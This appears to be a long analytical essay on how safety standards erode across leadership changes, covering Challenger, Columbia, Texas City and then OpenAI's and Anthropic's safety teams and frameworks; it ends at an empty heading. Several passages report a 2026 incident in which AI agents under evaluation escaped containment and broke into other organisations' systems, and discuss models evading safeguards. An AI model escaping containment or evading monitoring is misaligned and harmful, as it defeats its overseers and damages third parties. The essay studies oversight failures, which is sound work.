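The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle accident. It starts when something behaves in a way the design did not allow for. Suppose a reactor's temperature limit is 200 degrees, and one batch reaches 203 without harm. Engineers analyse it and conclude that the vessel can tolerate 203. They may well be right, but the next time a batch reaches 203, the team can cite the old analysis instead of doing a new one. After a few such batches, the team treats 203 as the limit, and a batch at 206 seems three degrees over instead of six.

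Accepted risk can grow even when everyone acts in good faith. Barkett and colleagues summarise Vaughan's account as saying that the people who authorised the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. She contrasted them with the "amoral calculator", a manager who knows the danger and decides that breaking the rule is worth it.

In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation for why standards so often move toward more risk, which Vaughan's steps do not explain by themselves. He pictured an organisation's work as a point moving inside three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money past the first, its staff have more work than they can bear past the second, and accidents happen past the third. Managers push away from the first boundary by cutting costs, while workers push away from the second by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both tend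 to move the work toward the third. Budgets and tired colleagues make the first two boundaries easy to see, but people may not know where the third is until an accident happens.

### What a new manager inherits

Someone who has been on a project from the start may remember its original limits, but a new manager mostly sees the latest ones. Past exceptions are on file as analysed and closed, and the staff are used to them. Reopening one means telling the team it was wrong, and perhaps the previous manager too, who may now be the new manager's boss.

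Suppose the reactor originally ran 50 degrees below the temperature at which its reaction would run out of control, and each of five successive leads accepts a margin 10% smaller than the one before. The margin falls to 45 degrees, then 40.5, 36.5, 32.8 and finally 29.5. The fifth lead gives up only 3.3 degrees, less than any of the others, and so looks the most cautious. A reviewer who compares each lead only with the previous one will find five 10% cuts, not the total cut of 41% from the original design.

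A run of successes makes the loss harder to notice. If every flight of a rocket has a 1% chance of disaster, there is still about a 79% chance that the first 24 flights will all succeed (0.99²⁴). Twenty-four successes therefore do little to show whether the risk is 1% or one in 10,000. The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on the programme's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, put the chance of failure at around 1%.

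### The O-rings

The shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of stacked steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The second ring was supposed to hold back the hot gas if the first failed. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters, and a contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them. On 28 January 1986, gas burned through a joint in *Challenger*'s right booster, and all seven people on board died.

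Engineers had found the weakness before any shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing as its designers had expected, which could leave the second ring without a tight fit. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" and recommended changing it. His branch chief signed two memos making similar objections, and a copy of the second went to George Hardy, who then managed the booster project. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, found no reply to either memo.

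NASA ranked shuttle parts by what would happen if they failed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, "Criticality 1" meant that failure could cost the vehicle or lives, and "1R" meant that this would happen only if a backup failed too. The joint's official status changed several times:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 24 November 1980 | NASA classes the joint as 1R, counting the second ring as a backup |
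| 17 December 1982 | Marshall changes the class to 1, because the second ring may not work |
| 28 March 1983 | Michael Weeks, at NASA headquarters, approves a waiver that lets the joint fly without a full backup |
| 30 March 1984 | NASA's top-level flight review accepts that gas may erode the rings |
| July 1985 | NASA places a launch constraint on the joint after a second ring erodes |

The 1982 change was a correction, made after Marshall's managers finally accepted Ray's view that the second ring stopped being a reliable backup once pressure reached about 40% of its expected maximum. But the programme's rules required backups, so NASA had to redesign the joint, stop flying or waive the rule. Weeks signed the waiver a week before the next launch. Two NASA officials told the commission that the agency had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied this, and recalled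 that the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

By March 1984 Lawrence Mulloy was in charge of the booster project. He shared Hardy's belief that the second ring would work except in the worst combination of manufacturing tolerances, although the official entry contained no such qualification. Some Marshall and Thiokol documents also still listed the joint as 1R long after the change. A manager could therefore inherit the waiver without feeling the alarm it should have caused.

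The designers had never expected gas to touch the rings at all, but it eroded one in flight for the first time in November 1981. After it happened again in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. Those figures left a safety margin of 0.005 inches, and Marshall recorded in its tracking system that the erosion was no reason to delay future launches.

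In April 1984 headquarters told Mulloy to carry out a formal review of the joints, but Thiokol did not finish its response until August 1985, and the shuttle kept flying while the review was pending. The launch constraint that the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes should have forced a decision, but Mulloy waived it for one flight after another. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, recounts that the night before the accident, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold weather could stiffen the rings and cause a disaster, but their executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay.

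The amount of damage that managers considered normal had grown, even though the people under them who understood the problem were still there. Hardy was still receiving warnings about the rings in 1984, and Ray was still disputing Thiokol's measurements, so this was not mainly a case of knowledge leaving with a manager.

### The foam

NASA redesigned the joint and resumed flights in September 1988. By then, a similar pattern had already developed with the insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris because the tiles protecting the orbiter from heat were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) records that debris did so much damage on the first flight, in 1981, that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. It also records that the rule stayed in force,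 although no mission ever met the requirements on debris strikes.

Some of the largest pieces of foam came from a ramp near the point where the orbiter attached to the tank. When a 19-by-12-inch piece broke off in June 1983, NASA recorded an anomaly, which meant someone had to resolve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the case after repairing the tiles, without recording any correction to the foam. By 1990 they were calling foam loss a "turnaround" issue, meaning it affected how long repairs took between flights. After another large loss in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an accepted risk, while another said it wasn't a safety issue. The following year, managers closed two more cases partly because the damage was "in-family", NASA's term for a problem within its past experience.

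In October 2002 a chunk of foam from the same ramp hit one of the boosters. This time managers did not record it as an anomaly. They asked the tank project to find the cause, but let the deadline slip until after the next two flights. At the review for the first of these, the tank's manager argued that the ramp's design had not changed and that foam had never done dangerous damage. The first claim was wrong, and the second relied on past luck. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam. The board later found that the ramp had shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with clear enough pictures to tell, or about 10%.

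On the second flight, in January 2003, foam from the ramp struck *Columbia*'s wing. Hot gas entered through the damage during re-entry, and the crew of seven died.

Some of the growth in accepted risk looks like forgetting. In December 1988, after debris hit the shuttle *Atlantis*, mission control had the crew inspect it with a camera on the second day. It landed with 707 dents and one tile missing, and a thick aluminium plate behind the gap may have prevented heat from burning through. When debris hit *Columbia* in 2003, the shuttle wasn't carrying the robotic arm that had held the camera, but managers also declined to request pictures from outside the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited the contrast as evidence that the programme lacked institutional memory.

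The last steps, however, did not require a new manager. Ron Dittemore, who ran the shuttle programme, chaired the October meeting that decided not to record an anomaly, and several managers who attended were closely involved in *Columbia*'s flight three months later. Standards can slip under one set of managers, but a handover makes it easier to miss how far they have already slipped.

### Budgets and reorganisations

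After *Challenger*, NASA appointed new directors at its three human spaceflight centres and moved management of the shuttle programme to headquarters so that the centres would communicate better. It also created a safety office at headquarters, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board points out that its head never got the direct authority over safety staff that the *Challenger* commission had recommended. Safety staff at the centres still depended on money from the programmes they were supposed to check.

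Another reform, the transfer of shuttle management to NASA headquarters after *Challenger*, lasted about ten years. Daniel Goldin, who became NASA's administrator in 1992, wanted headquarters to set strategy and leave operations to the centres. In 1996 he moved shuttle management back to the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Bryan O'Connor, who headed the programme at headquarters, told him that this would restore the flawed structure from before the accident. Goldin listened to his objections several times but went ahead, and O'Connor resigned. Goldin's successor, Sean O'Keefe, returned management to headquarters in 2002.

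The shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade, and the workforce, including contractors, fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002. An advisory report in 1995 called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended less NASA oversight. By late 2002, managers were trying to fit ten flights into less than 16 months to finish a stage of the space station on time.

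The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw "no straightforward answer" to whether the budgets had made flying unsafe, though it thought the programme was operating "too close to too many margins". It found no evidence that giving many contracts to one company had by itself added technical risk, but thought the transfer of responsibilities had made communication harder. It said plainly that NASA had still not fixed the causes of the institutional failure behind *Challenger*, and that another accident was likely if it didn't.

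### Would another manager have resisted?

Who was in charge may have mattered little, because the same budgets and deadlines would have pushed anyone in the same direction. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's findings offer considerable support for this view. In the 17 years between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, NASA's administrators changed, as did Congress and the White House, but the agency still depended on politicians who approved ambitious plans and then limited the funding. The board warned that NASA could not solve its problems just by replacing people.

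BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in March 2005, provides similar evidence. The US Chemical Safety Board found that cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's top executives had weakened safety there. A separate panel, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, found that BP had not provided effective safety leadership at any of its five American refineries, which suggests that the trouble did not come only from the manager at Texas City.

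Even under schedule and budget pressure, NASA kept some standards strict. It delayed launches, sometimes for months, to deal with faulty wiring and cracked parts in the fuel system, because it had classed those problems as serious. Earlier reviews had classed foam and O-ring damage as tolerable, so a manager short of time and money had good reason to let those problems wait. Pressure and inherited classifications are therefore hard to separate as explanations, since pressure helped produce the classifications, which then determined which standards later pressure could loosen.

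Managers also differed in how they responded. O'Connor resigned, but this didn't stop the transfer he objected to. Roy Bridges, the director of the Kennedy Space Center, threatened to resign if NASA did not reverse cuts to his staff, especially those working on safety. After looking at the US Navy's submarine programmes, the board recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

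Hindsight complicates all of these judgments. Every shuttle flight produced many anomalies, and most of those that managers accepted never hurt anyone. Investigators start with the anomaly that caused harm and trace it backward, so the path to the accident looks clearer to them than it could have to managers at the time.

### Applying the idea to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that the leading AI companies are exposed to the same process. They compare these companies with NASA before *Challenger*, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant before its 1979 accident, and Boeing during the development of the 737 MAX. They see four common mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, warnings that fail to reach people with authority, and weakened independent oversight.

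For production pressure, they mostly cite theoretical and general work on competition in AI, which explains why a company might cut corners but does not show that any manager did. Part of their evidence for false assurance is research on how tests miss dangerous behaviour. They also cite OpenAI's own report on a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised other organisations' systems. The report comes from inside a company, but a containment failure does not show that earlier successes had led managers to relax their standards.

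The third parallel has the most direct support. Several safety researchers who left AI companies have publicly described how products took priority over safety, and some said standards slipped as releases passed without visible harm. These are first-hand accounts, though people who resign in protest may not be typical of their colleagues. Barkett and colleagues leave a systematic analysis of this testimony to future work.

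There is public evidence of weaker oversight of AI companies, which write their own safety policies, run many of the tests and decide whether they have passed. This is a good reason to worry about the checks on these companies, but the parallel with Boeing is only partial. Boeing's regulator had decades of experience and gradually delegated more of its work, while AI companies have never had an equally established regulator whose oversight could erode.

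In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from *Challenger*, the Therac-25 and other disasters to AI in general. Like Leveson and Turner, they treat safety as a property of the whole system, and they argue that AI developers concentrate too much on improving models and test scores. In one of their examples, a model that helped decide which patients should get extra care used past spending as a measure of medical need. It therefore underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the American health system spends less for equivalent conditions. The developers had been worried about bias but did not see that their measure would introduce it. The case is well documented and involves a real product, but the fault was in the original design, so it can't show standards declining from one manager to the next.

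Neither paper follows one safety limit inside an AI company through a series of managers, as investigators did for the O-rings and the foam. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions, and that "consistency is not proof". They suggest examining successive versions of the companies' safety policies. Changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but should tend to follow competitors' moves if standards are slipping. A researcher could add the dates on which technical leads changed, and compare each new version with the first one as well as the previous one.

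## OpenAI's changes of safety leadership, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI suits this comparison because it has published two full versions of its safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and because most of the people who led its safety work in 2023 have since left or changed jobs.

None of the safety leads had the final say over risk. They ran teams and could argue for budgets, tests and written promises, but under both versions of the framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides. Sam Altman has been chief executive throughout, apart from a few days in November 2023 after the board fired him. Among the safety leads, Ilya Sutskever came closest to being the company's technical lead, because he was a co-founder, chief scientist and board member as well as joint head of a safety team.

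### Who led what

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. The company gave up looking for a replacement and divided the work among three teams, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), citing The Information. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Superalignment on controlling future systems smarter than people, and Preparedness on assessing models for serious risks. Two smaller teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, existed for part of the period.

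| Function | Lead | Dates | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Dario Amodei's group | Until 2020 | Left to found Anthropic |
| Alignment research | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike (Superalignment) | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Alignment research | John Schulman | Until August 2024 | Left for Anthropic |
| Alignment research | Mia Glaese | In post by July 2026 | Took charge of research and safety together |
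| Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | 2023 to July 2024 | OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning |
| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Moved to healthcare work |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | OpenAI gave each subject its own leader |
| Safety Systems | Lilian Weng | Until 2024 | Left the company |
| Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | Left the company |
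| Safety Systems | Saachi Jain | From July 2026 | Interim head at first, under Glaese |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 | Resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to early 2026 | OpenAI disbanded the team, and Achiam resigned in July 2026 |

Some dates are approximate because OpenAI did not announce every change. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, learned of Candela's move from LinkedIn, where he wrote that he had become an intern on a healthcare team three weeks earlier.

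*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, recounts that Amodei, his sister Daniela and other colleagues left to found Anthropic. OpenAI had no safety framework when they left in 2020, so there are no published limits to compare from before and after their departure.

Leadership of Safety Systems changed most smoothly. Heidecke succeeded Weng, and Jain succeeded Heidecke. The work under Heidecke included aligning models and testing them for dangerous capabilities. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the safety teams now answer to Glaese, whose newly created job also covers research.

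OpenAI disbanded both small teams. Brundage advised the company on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. When he resigned, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and cited limits on what he could publish. Other departments absorbed his team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes Achiam's group as seven people who promoted the company's stated mission. OpenAI moved them elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". Seven people with that task could hardly replace Superalignment, a research team of about 25, though The Next Web calls the group its successor.

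OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and it outlasted nearly all the people first attached to it. Its original members included Altman, Mądry, Weng and Schulman. By April 2025 all four had left the committee, the company or their safety posts, according to Obsolete, but the committee still existed and had an outside chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Its power to review management's safety decisions helps only if its members use it, but no single resignation can abolish the committee.

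The departures continued through 2026. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the internal group that advises management on safety, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left soon afterwards, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. The departures were not limited to safety. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer left in the same period. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

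### The pledge of 20% of compute

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team a fifth of "the compute we've secured to date" (processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips), spread over four years. Because the promise covered only compute secured by that month, the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If total capacity doubled every year, that share would fall from 20% to 10% after one year and 1.25% after four.

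The schedule was just as vague. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team who said that nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI meant to leave most of it until the fourth year, it could have given the team very little by May 2024 without yet breaking its promise.

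The half-dozen people Kahn spoke to agreed that the team never got close to 20%. It drew on the ordinary computing budget, which was reset every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* puts the share at between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware. It summarizes a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026 (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026).

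The refusals began while both leads were still in their jobs, so the resignations in May 2024 cannot have caused the refusals. The shortage of compute probably helped drive Leike out. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

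Sutskever had stopped leading the team long before he resigned. In November 2023 he voted to fire Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse after this, and the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about it. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be right, since a team already short of chips could easily get fewer after losing its most powerful supporter.

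Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and people close to a team may overrate its claim on a shared budget. Even so, the shortage is hard to blame on a careless successor. Leike knew what the company had promised and wanted the promise kept, but could not make managers keep it. The pledge also lacked most of what a good decision record contains, such as a way to measure the amount promised and an owner who could demand it.

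The resignations ended the team. OpenAI reassigned its members, and within three months Schulman had left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained that August. Some of them were doing similar work in other teams, so less research was lost than the end of the team suggests. The pledge's four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI could still try to meet it by counting safety work across the company, but nobody outside could check the result without an agreed way of counting.

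### The Preparedness Framework, 2023 and 2025

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Mądry, a professor at MIT, had set up the team that would run it. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a role it described as bigger, although someone who saw the announcement told The Information that the role seemed less prominent. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Candela replaced him and stepped down about three weeks before OpenAI published the framework's second version on 15 April 2025.

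The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) where they differ most.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological risks and other forms of autonomy go on a research list, and persuasion leaves the framework |
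| Releasing a model | Only if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | A model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Developing it further | Only if the risk after safeguards is "high" or lower | For "Critical" capability, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Testing for misuse | Includes versions trained further for a particular misuse | Uses versions that rarely refuse; further training depends on the access users will have |
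| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before each release the framework covers, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties will audit the evaluations | Third parties test if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testing is feasible |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | Dropped as a priority in favour of continuous attempts to break the safeguards |
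| Models that act against human wishes | One sentence, about critical risk | Several kinds of safeguard, including for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability |
| Less careful competitors | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them |
| Who does the work | A Preparedness team, with monthly reports to management and the board | No Preparedness team named; a Safety Advisory Group oversees the work with the head of safety |

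Some of the changes made the framework stronger. In 2023 OpenAI planned to judge safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the protected model. It later rightly called this approach flawed. A model that refuses a direct question may still answer a disguised one. The new version requires a separate assessment of each safeguard and lets employees request a summary of test results. Part of the Critical threshold for cyberattacks also became easier to reach. It had referred to finding serious flaws "across all software projects" and now refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the strictest rules could apply sooner.

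The promises about audits, drills and specially trained test models became weaker. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", pointing to the test models. The framework's change log partly supports the word "quietly". It lists the end of the drills and the removal of persuasion, with reasons, but it has no entry for the weaker promise on audits or the missing Preparedness team, and it presents the new approach to testing as added detail. A future head of safety who read only the 2025 version would not learn that these promises had existed.

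OpenAI may have stopped keeping some of its safety commitments before it changed their wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed and generally unfriendly comparison of the two versions, argues that the company had already ignored its commitments to independent audits and specially trained test models. It calls the new wording on outside checks "weaker but more honest". If that is right, comparing the documents alone would date the loss of these practices too late. Staff may not have noticed the change. One former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised."

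The revision was probably not a case of a newcomer discarding an old lead's rules, although its date suggests a link with Candela's exit. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new version. People who knew the old rules evidently helped to change them, which makes this largely an informed reversal. It is harder to say whether Mądry would have resisted, because he had left the job nine months before the revision.

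OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because of both new knowledge and competition. It cited a year of experience, faster releases and models that would soon pose severe risks. One clause explicitly ties OpenAI's safeguards to what less careful rivals do. To lower a safeguard under this clause, OpenAI must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the clause because of these conditions, but doubts that the company would keep to it. Anthropic and Google have also revised their commitments.

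The main weakness of the new version is probably the phrase "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what this would mean in practice in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It gave examples of safeguards and tests but set no general level of confidence that they must reach, so a cautious lead and a hurried one could both claim to have met the standard.

### The framework under strain

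In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. In a separate document on legal requirements, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Two months later, its models escaped containment and broke into organisations including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Critics argued that OpenAI might already have crossed the line at which it had promised to "halt further development", according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

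On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. It had found that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had paused work on Astra, including about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and had put its largest training run on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) also reports the pause. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold. It linked to the April 2025 framework as the one OpenAI had applied, so the first Critical model seems to have arrived before the framework update that was supposed to precede it.

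The pause is evidence that the framework still influenced decisions after Mądry, Candela and Heidecke had gone. The extent of its influence is uncertain, because by August the company had also suffered an embarrassing breach and faced public criticism. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied its new measures were simply a reaction to the breach.

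### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), published on 17 August, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned biological risks, cyber risks and other subjects to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (famesystems, 2026), another account of the report, adds that Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, was moving to other work. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

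The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Neither side disputed that different senior staff were now in charge of each subject.

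The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a team. OpenAI may well have ended the team if a team needs its own head and joint responsibility for judging a model's risks, but the team still exists if several specialists under one executive are enough. OpenAI had described a similar arrangement in April 2025, after Candela stepped down, when it told Obsolete that preparedness work was spread across several teams. Scandinaro's appointment gave the team a head again for about six months.

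The reorganisation cannot have caused the Hugging Face breach, which happened earlier, when OpenAI indisputably still had a Preparedness team. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

### Separate or integrated safety teams

OpenAI has made much the same argument for integration since 2024. When critics attacked the end of Superalignment, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, answered that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" with rigorous testing. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, described the company as moving the researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping them isolated, though he thought critics had good reason for scepticism. In July 2026 the research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that integration would give safety work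 an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Chen also told Wired, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, that faster training and releases had made safety harder to coordinate.

This has some merit. A safety team that first sees a model a week before launch can ask for a delay or add a filter, but it cannot change how the company trained the model. Someone who works beside the developers can object while changes are still easy to make. A separate team can also be weak. Superalignment had its own name, famous leads and a public promise of resources, but still had to ask research managers for chips.

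The critics answer that people inside a research organisation have less power to delay or block releases it wants. NASA had this problem before the *Columbia* accident, and OpenAI's separate safety teams never had the independence that the accident's investigators recommended. Under both versions of the framework, management could decide without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group. Moving the teams into research may therefore have reduced their formal power less than the comparison with NASA suggests, although a head of safety who reports to a head of research may find it harder to take a disagreement to the chief executive.

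Constantin adds that after the July changes no single team has a complete view of the risks, even though dangerous capabilities can combine. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its risk categories were likely to interact, and in 2025 that a model good at both hacking and long independent work could get past the safeguards meant to contain it. Suppose the cyber leader finds that a model can sometimes escape its test environment, while the self-improvement leader finds that the same model can run experiments for days without help. Each result might look tolerable alone, so someone has to consider them together. In the new structure that is presumably Jain, with help from the Safety Advisory Group. Critics can reasonably doubt that one executive with many other duties will do this as well as a team whose main job it is.

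Gizmodo points out that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI reorganised its safety work to release products faster. The repeated reorganisations could equally have happened because a young industry is still working out where safety checks belong. More departures would not show which explanation is right, since people leave good structures as well as bad ones.

A record of disagreements would be more informative. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally. Outsiders could compare the periods before and after July 2026 if OpenAI published, even a year late, how often the group asked for a delay or a stronger safeguard and how often management agreed. A sharp fall in requests could mean that developers were fixing problems earlier or that safety staff had stopped objecting, so the documents would also have to show when safety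 staff first raised each problem and what changed as a result.

Testing times are similarly ambiguous. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, and a company spokesperson suggested the report was unfair. A short final test is less worrying if safety staff have already studied the model throughout its training. OpenAI could support its case by publishing when safety staff first had access to each model and how many hours they spent on it before launch.

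OpenAI has given one useful figure on safety resources. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, and that OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. This suggests that OpenAI will devote resources to safety even without a separate team. The figure's resemblance to the 2023 pledge is a coincidence, because the monitoring covers today's models, while Superalignment was supposed to research the control of future ones. Annual figures for each kind of work, counted the same way every year, would show whether integration had protected the longer-term research or absorbed it.

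Incident reports could show whether critics are right that dividing safety work by subject leaves no one looking at the risks together. The division is a likely cause if later failures mostly involve combinations of risks that two leaders assessed separately. If most failures instead happen because one leader misjudged a single subject, a central team might have made the same mistake.

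## Changed leaders and changed commitments at other AI organisations

OpenAI changed most of its safety leads and many of its safety promises within three years, so it is hard to tell whether one change led to the other. Comparisons with other AI organisations can help show whether safety promises can weaken without a change of lead and whether they can survive one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

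Most of Anthropic's founders have stayed, and Dario Amodei is still chief executive. Under the company's recent policies, he and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a model's risks are acceptable.

Anthropic (2023) introduced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, graded sets of safeguards loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required higher levels for more capable models. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outran its ability to meet the safety requirements. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described this promise as perhaps the most notable part of the framework.

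Anthropic also rejected the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous, with one narrow exception. Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe.

In October 2024, Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Both were co-founders; Kaplan was chief science officer, and McCandlish, who had held the post for a year, was chief technology officer. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) announced Kaplan's appointment and restated the company's "core commitment" not to train or deploy models without safeguards that kept risks acceptable.

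The same revision made the exception much wider. Anthropic now said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic left the wider exception out of its list of notable changes. It presumably drafted the revision while McCandlish still held the post, so Kaplan's arrival is a poor explanation for the change.

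Another change in 2024 gave the officer more discretion. Anthropic had originally relied on tests chosen in advance, but now its staff had to argue that a model was safely below each threshold, and Amodei and Kaplan would judge the argument. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that safety now depended on the two men's personal judgment. In its change log, Anthropic in effect replied that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict. Both points have merit, but relying more on judgment also makes the choice of officer more important.

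Kaplan's first months in the post offer some evidence that the commitment held. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show convincingly that its models would not help novices produce chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. These included filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The danger was uncertain when the company acted, and Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months later, after a large trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

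That same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. It argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users getting past the filters than from a stolen model. Karnofsky said some staff had believed the standard covered such employees, but he thought preventing theft by them was unrealistic in the time available.

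### The February 2026 revision

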